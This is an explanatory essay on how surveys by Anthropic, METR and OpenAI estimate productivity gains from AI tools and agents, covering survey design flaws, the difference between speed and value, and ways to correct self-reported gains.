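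Staff also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude, or about 16% of all their work, would not have happened otherwise. Examples included interactive dashboards and experiments that nobody would have run by hand. If this work also made up 16% of their output and was worth nothing, the 50% gain would shrink to 26%. The true gain in value is probably between 26% and 50%.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work. A person who handed over 20% and spent no time on it would get 25% more done. Full delegation can therefore account for at most about half of a 50% gain for these people, and supervised use probably produced most of the gain.

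The main weakness of this inference is that Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire, did not define "fully delegate". Some respondents may have taken it to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. On the strict reading, an autonomous run whose result a person reviews would not count. The survey's lowest answer, 0–20%, also grouped people who could delegate nothing with people who could delegate a full day's work each week.

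### Why staff kept the rest

In the interviews, engineers said they gave Claude work that was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or dull. Most of their reasons for keeping other work match terms in the simple model of delegation. One person didn't use Claude for tasks under ten minutes, where there is little time to save. Another knew so much about the team's code that putting that knowledge into a prompt would have taken longer than doing the work. Staff kept closer control where checking took a long time or a mistake would be serious. A security engineer described a clever proposal from Claude that was dangerous in a way only an experienced person would notice.

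Staff mostly handled high-level planning themselves, along with design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organization. Better execution by the agent would not remove the need for that taste and knowledge, but staff said that what they delegated kept changing, and Claude Code was already taking about twice as many actions between human inputs as it had six months earlier. Enjoyment also affected what staff delegated, though the delegation formula omits it. One engineer was less likely to use Claude for more exciting tasks, and on average staff said they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with it.

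Some people reported spending more time on tasks when they used Claude. Some of them had to debug its code or work out code they hadn't written. Others persisted, with Claude's help, on problems they would once have dropped, which may be a benefit. Anthropic could not tell where people reinvested the time they saved.

### Who answered, and what they could answer

Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered posts in Anthropic's Slack channels and 64 answered direct messages sent to 207 people. People with strong views on Claude were probably more likely to reply. The questionnaire also asked for names, so staff knew their employer could see who rated its product poorly. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

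The answer options may also have raised the estimates. Staff rating the effect on productivity had one option for getting less done, one for no change and six for getting more done. The top option, which about 14% of respondents chose, was "more than 100%", so staff reporting a threefold or a tenfold gain would have given the same answer.

Anthropic offers two reasons to believe the survey's 50% estimate. First, the tasks that slowed developers down in METR's first trial resemble the ones Anthropic's staff avoid delegating. Choosing tasks this way could plausibly increase their gains, but it doesn't make them better at estimating those gains. Second, Anthropic recorded a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineering organization adopted Claude Code. This roughly agrees with the survey, though the number of pull requests can rise without an equal rise in value.

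### Four times the output

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. That condition should have excluded projects people took on only because AI made them easy, but it would not have excluded extra tasks within a project, such as a tenth version of a chart.

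Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has shown that developers can overestimate what they gain from AI. Anthropic still considers the overall claim plausible.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, takes the figure literally to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its current situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. If that were true, the writer would expect powerful AI much sooner.

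The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that the speedup of a whole company's work is not the average of its employees' speedups. Suppose half of a project's work becomes seven times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up. The average speedup is fourfold, but if the two halves must be done one after the other, the project finishes only 1.75 times as fast. Another commenter agreed with the principle but doubted that it was the main reason for the gap between the survey and the company's overall pace.

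Kwa's model provides a rough check on the median respondent's estimate of a fourfold rise in output per person. In the model, such a rise would have made Anthropic about 2.2 times as fast, but the company said in April and, according to Brinsa, again in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace. If AI had made the company 1.5 times as fast in March, the model implies that output per person had roughly doubled, half the median estimate.

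### Sixteen answers about replacing a researcher

Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. It used the results in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the lack of detail in the answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

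Even if all 16 people had answered "no", the result would be compatible with about one in six similar staff believing that the model could do the job. The question also does not measure partial progress. A model that did half of a junior researcher's work could greatly speed up research, and everyone could still truthfully answer that it was not a replacement. METR similarly criticized the whole report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

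METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options.

The 16 also estimated how much the model raised their productivity, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. Because the group is so small, removing one 700% answer would lower the mean to about 115%. One LessWrong commenter divided the 4× from March by the 2.52× implied by the 152% mean and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better than Opus 4.6 at raising productivity. The 59% is unreliable because the 4× is a median, the 2.52× is a mean, and the two surveys had different respondents.

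### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR designed its survey of 349 technical workers to measure value separately from speed. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about value in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
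- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

The median answers implied gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while the median speed gain was threefold.

METR gives an example of how a speedup can differ from the gain in the value of work. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The other 36 hours are unchanged. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, a speedup of 3.9. But the academic would never have spent three weeks building the website by hand. If it is worth as much as eight hours of ordinary work, the week is worth 44 hours instead of 40, a gain of 10%.

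Gains in value can differ from gains in speed for other reasons. If a person finishes twice as many analyses but the later ones matter less, the value of their work less than doubles. AI can also make possible work that is worth more than anything the person could have done before, which a speed figure doesn't measure. METR expected an even larger gap between speed and value than it found.

Respondents to METR's survey answered the questions about value inconsistently. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half of its value in one month. The two sets of answers differed meaningfully, so many respondents probably didn't have a definite number in mind.

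Asked with the same wording about each date, the median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The estimated gain grew by about half in the first year, and respondents expected it to grow by a quarter in the second. The March 2025 estimate is doubtful because that month falls in the middle of the trial in which AI slowed down experienced developers who believed it was speeding them up.

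### Two percent of the people who got an email

METR recruited respondents through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took the survey, although METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought unusually hard about it or hold unusual views. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. Heavier users, people with more experience of AI tools and people at startups reported larger gains.

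METR's own staff responded at a much higher rate and reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may know that people tend to overestimate AI's benefits and correct for it, or they may overcorrect. Their work may also suit AI less well, or leave them less room to shift toward tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favors the first explanation. If it is right, telling respondents about past errors before they answer could make their estimates more accurate, but it could also simply lower everyone's estimates.

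METR also examined the answers of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described abilities that METR doubted agents had. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought speed or quantity described the gain better than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. Extreme answers like these barely affect a median but can raise an average a lot.

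The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which looks consistent with large gains. METR considers this weak evidence because it had Claude estimate the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and employees receive only part of the value of their work, so they may be willing to pay far less than the tools are worth to their employer.

### Trading colleagues for agents

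OpenAI asked a similar question about teams for its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent of 101 would give up 40% of the people on their team to have frontier agents for three months.

This answer implies a productivity gain, though nobody was asked to estimate one. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, and a team's output rises in proportion to its size, each of the six does the work of 1.67 people. If output instead rises with the square root of headcount, because people duplicate work and have to coordinate, losing 40% of the team reduces output by only 23%, and the implied gain falls to a factor of about 1.3.

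Both figures are close to METR's range of 1.4 to 2 and well below the fourfold output that Anthropic's researchers reported. This may be because the question makes people consider what agents are worth instead of how fast they work. But nobody had to give up a colleague, and three months may be too short for a team to feel the loss of expertise. Respondents may also have imagined different alternatives, since someone who compared frontier agents with last year's agents would give up fewer people than someone who compared them with no agents.

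The staff OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless, low-value output. Even so, one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas.

Slop is a particular problem for self-reports because it may waste the time of people other than the respondent. Suppose a researcher saves an hour by having an agent write a long report, and five colleagues each need 15 more minutes to read it. The researcher truthfully reports saving an hour, but the team has lost a net 15 minutes. Long autonomous runs could make this worse, since they can produce more text and code than the person who started them has read.

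### How to correct self-reports

The simplest way to correct reported gains is to divide them by a measured overestimate. Dividing the twofold gain in value reported in METR's survey for March 2026 by the 1.5-fold overestimate from its first trial gives a gain of about 1.3-fold. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people on the same measure, so nobody knows whether the 1.5-fold correction applies to value, to researchers or to newer agents.

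Overestimation affects trends less. If people overestimate by the same factor every year, the error cancels out when one year's answer is divided by another's. The roughly 50% increase that METR's respondents reported between March 2025 and March 2026 would then still hold. But they estimated both years at the same time, and people may remember the past as worse than it was. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would also show whether their forecasts for 2027 match what they later report.

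Checking answers against one another removes careless responses but can't detect an error that all respondents make. METR dropped ten of its original 359 respondents, most often because the shares of working time they gave were impossible.

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers see results across a team, so they are more likely to notice time that colleagues lose to poor output. But a manager who has justified a large AI budget may also have reason to report a large gain. Anonymous answers would reduce the pressure on AI companies' staff to praise their employer's product, as Anthropic acknowledges.

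METR also suggests attaching a real consequence to the question about giving up AI. People would state what they would accept in exchange for giving it up for a month, and some of them would then have to do so. This would give them a reason to answer carefully, and researchers could compare their work during that month with their estimates. Recruitment would be difficult, since many developers already refuse to do without AI for part of their work.

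Researchers can also check surveys against records of what people produced. Lorica reports that METR had both employee surveys and benchmark results for its autumn assessment of Anthropic and based its main estimate on the benchmarks.

### Few questions about how people use agents

Respondents who say that AI doubled the value of their work are combining the effects of quick questions, supervised sessions and agents that ran overnight, so none of these gains can be attributed to autonomous runs alone.

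In a 2025 questionnaire, Anthropic asked its staff how they divided their time between agentic tools such as Claude Code and conversational ones such as chat. This came closer than most surveys to separating supervised from autonomous use, but the published study reports only that Claude Code made up most of their use. Even the full answers would not separate the two, since a person who approves every action in Claude Code is supervising it closely.

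The question about full delegation is a better guide to autonomy, but it measures the share of work delegated, not the gain in productivity. Anthropic later asked a looser version of it in a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% thought AI could handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% thought it could handle 60% to 90%, and about 4% thought it could do their whole job. The headline overstates this result, because the first group could include many people who chose less than half, and the share who chose half or more could be as low as 18%. The answers also don't show whether a person would have to steer the AI.

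METR asked respondents what permissions they gave agents and how they reviewed the results, but has not yet analyzed the answers. The answers might show whether people who leave agents alone report larger gains than people who check each step. This comparison would have the same selection effects as usage records, because people who trust agents are likely to supervise them less and rate them more highly.

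Researchers could adapt METR's question about months to measure the effect of autonomy directly, by asking how long last month's work would have taken with the same AI if the person had needed to check it every few steps. If someone answers 1.2 months, and two months without any AI, supervised use would account for a 1.67-fold speedup and autonomous runs would add 20% to that. People may answer this question more accurately than one about having no AI, because many use both modes in the same week. No published survey appears to have asked it.
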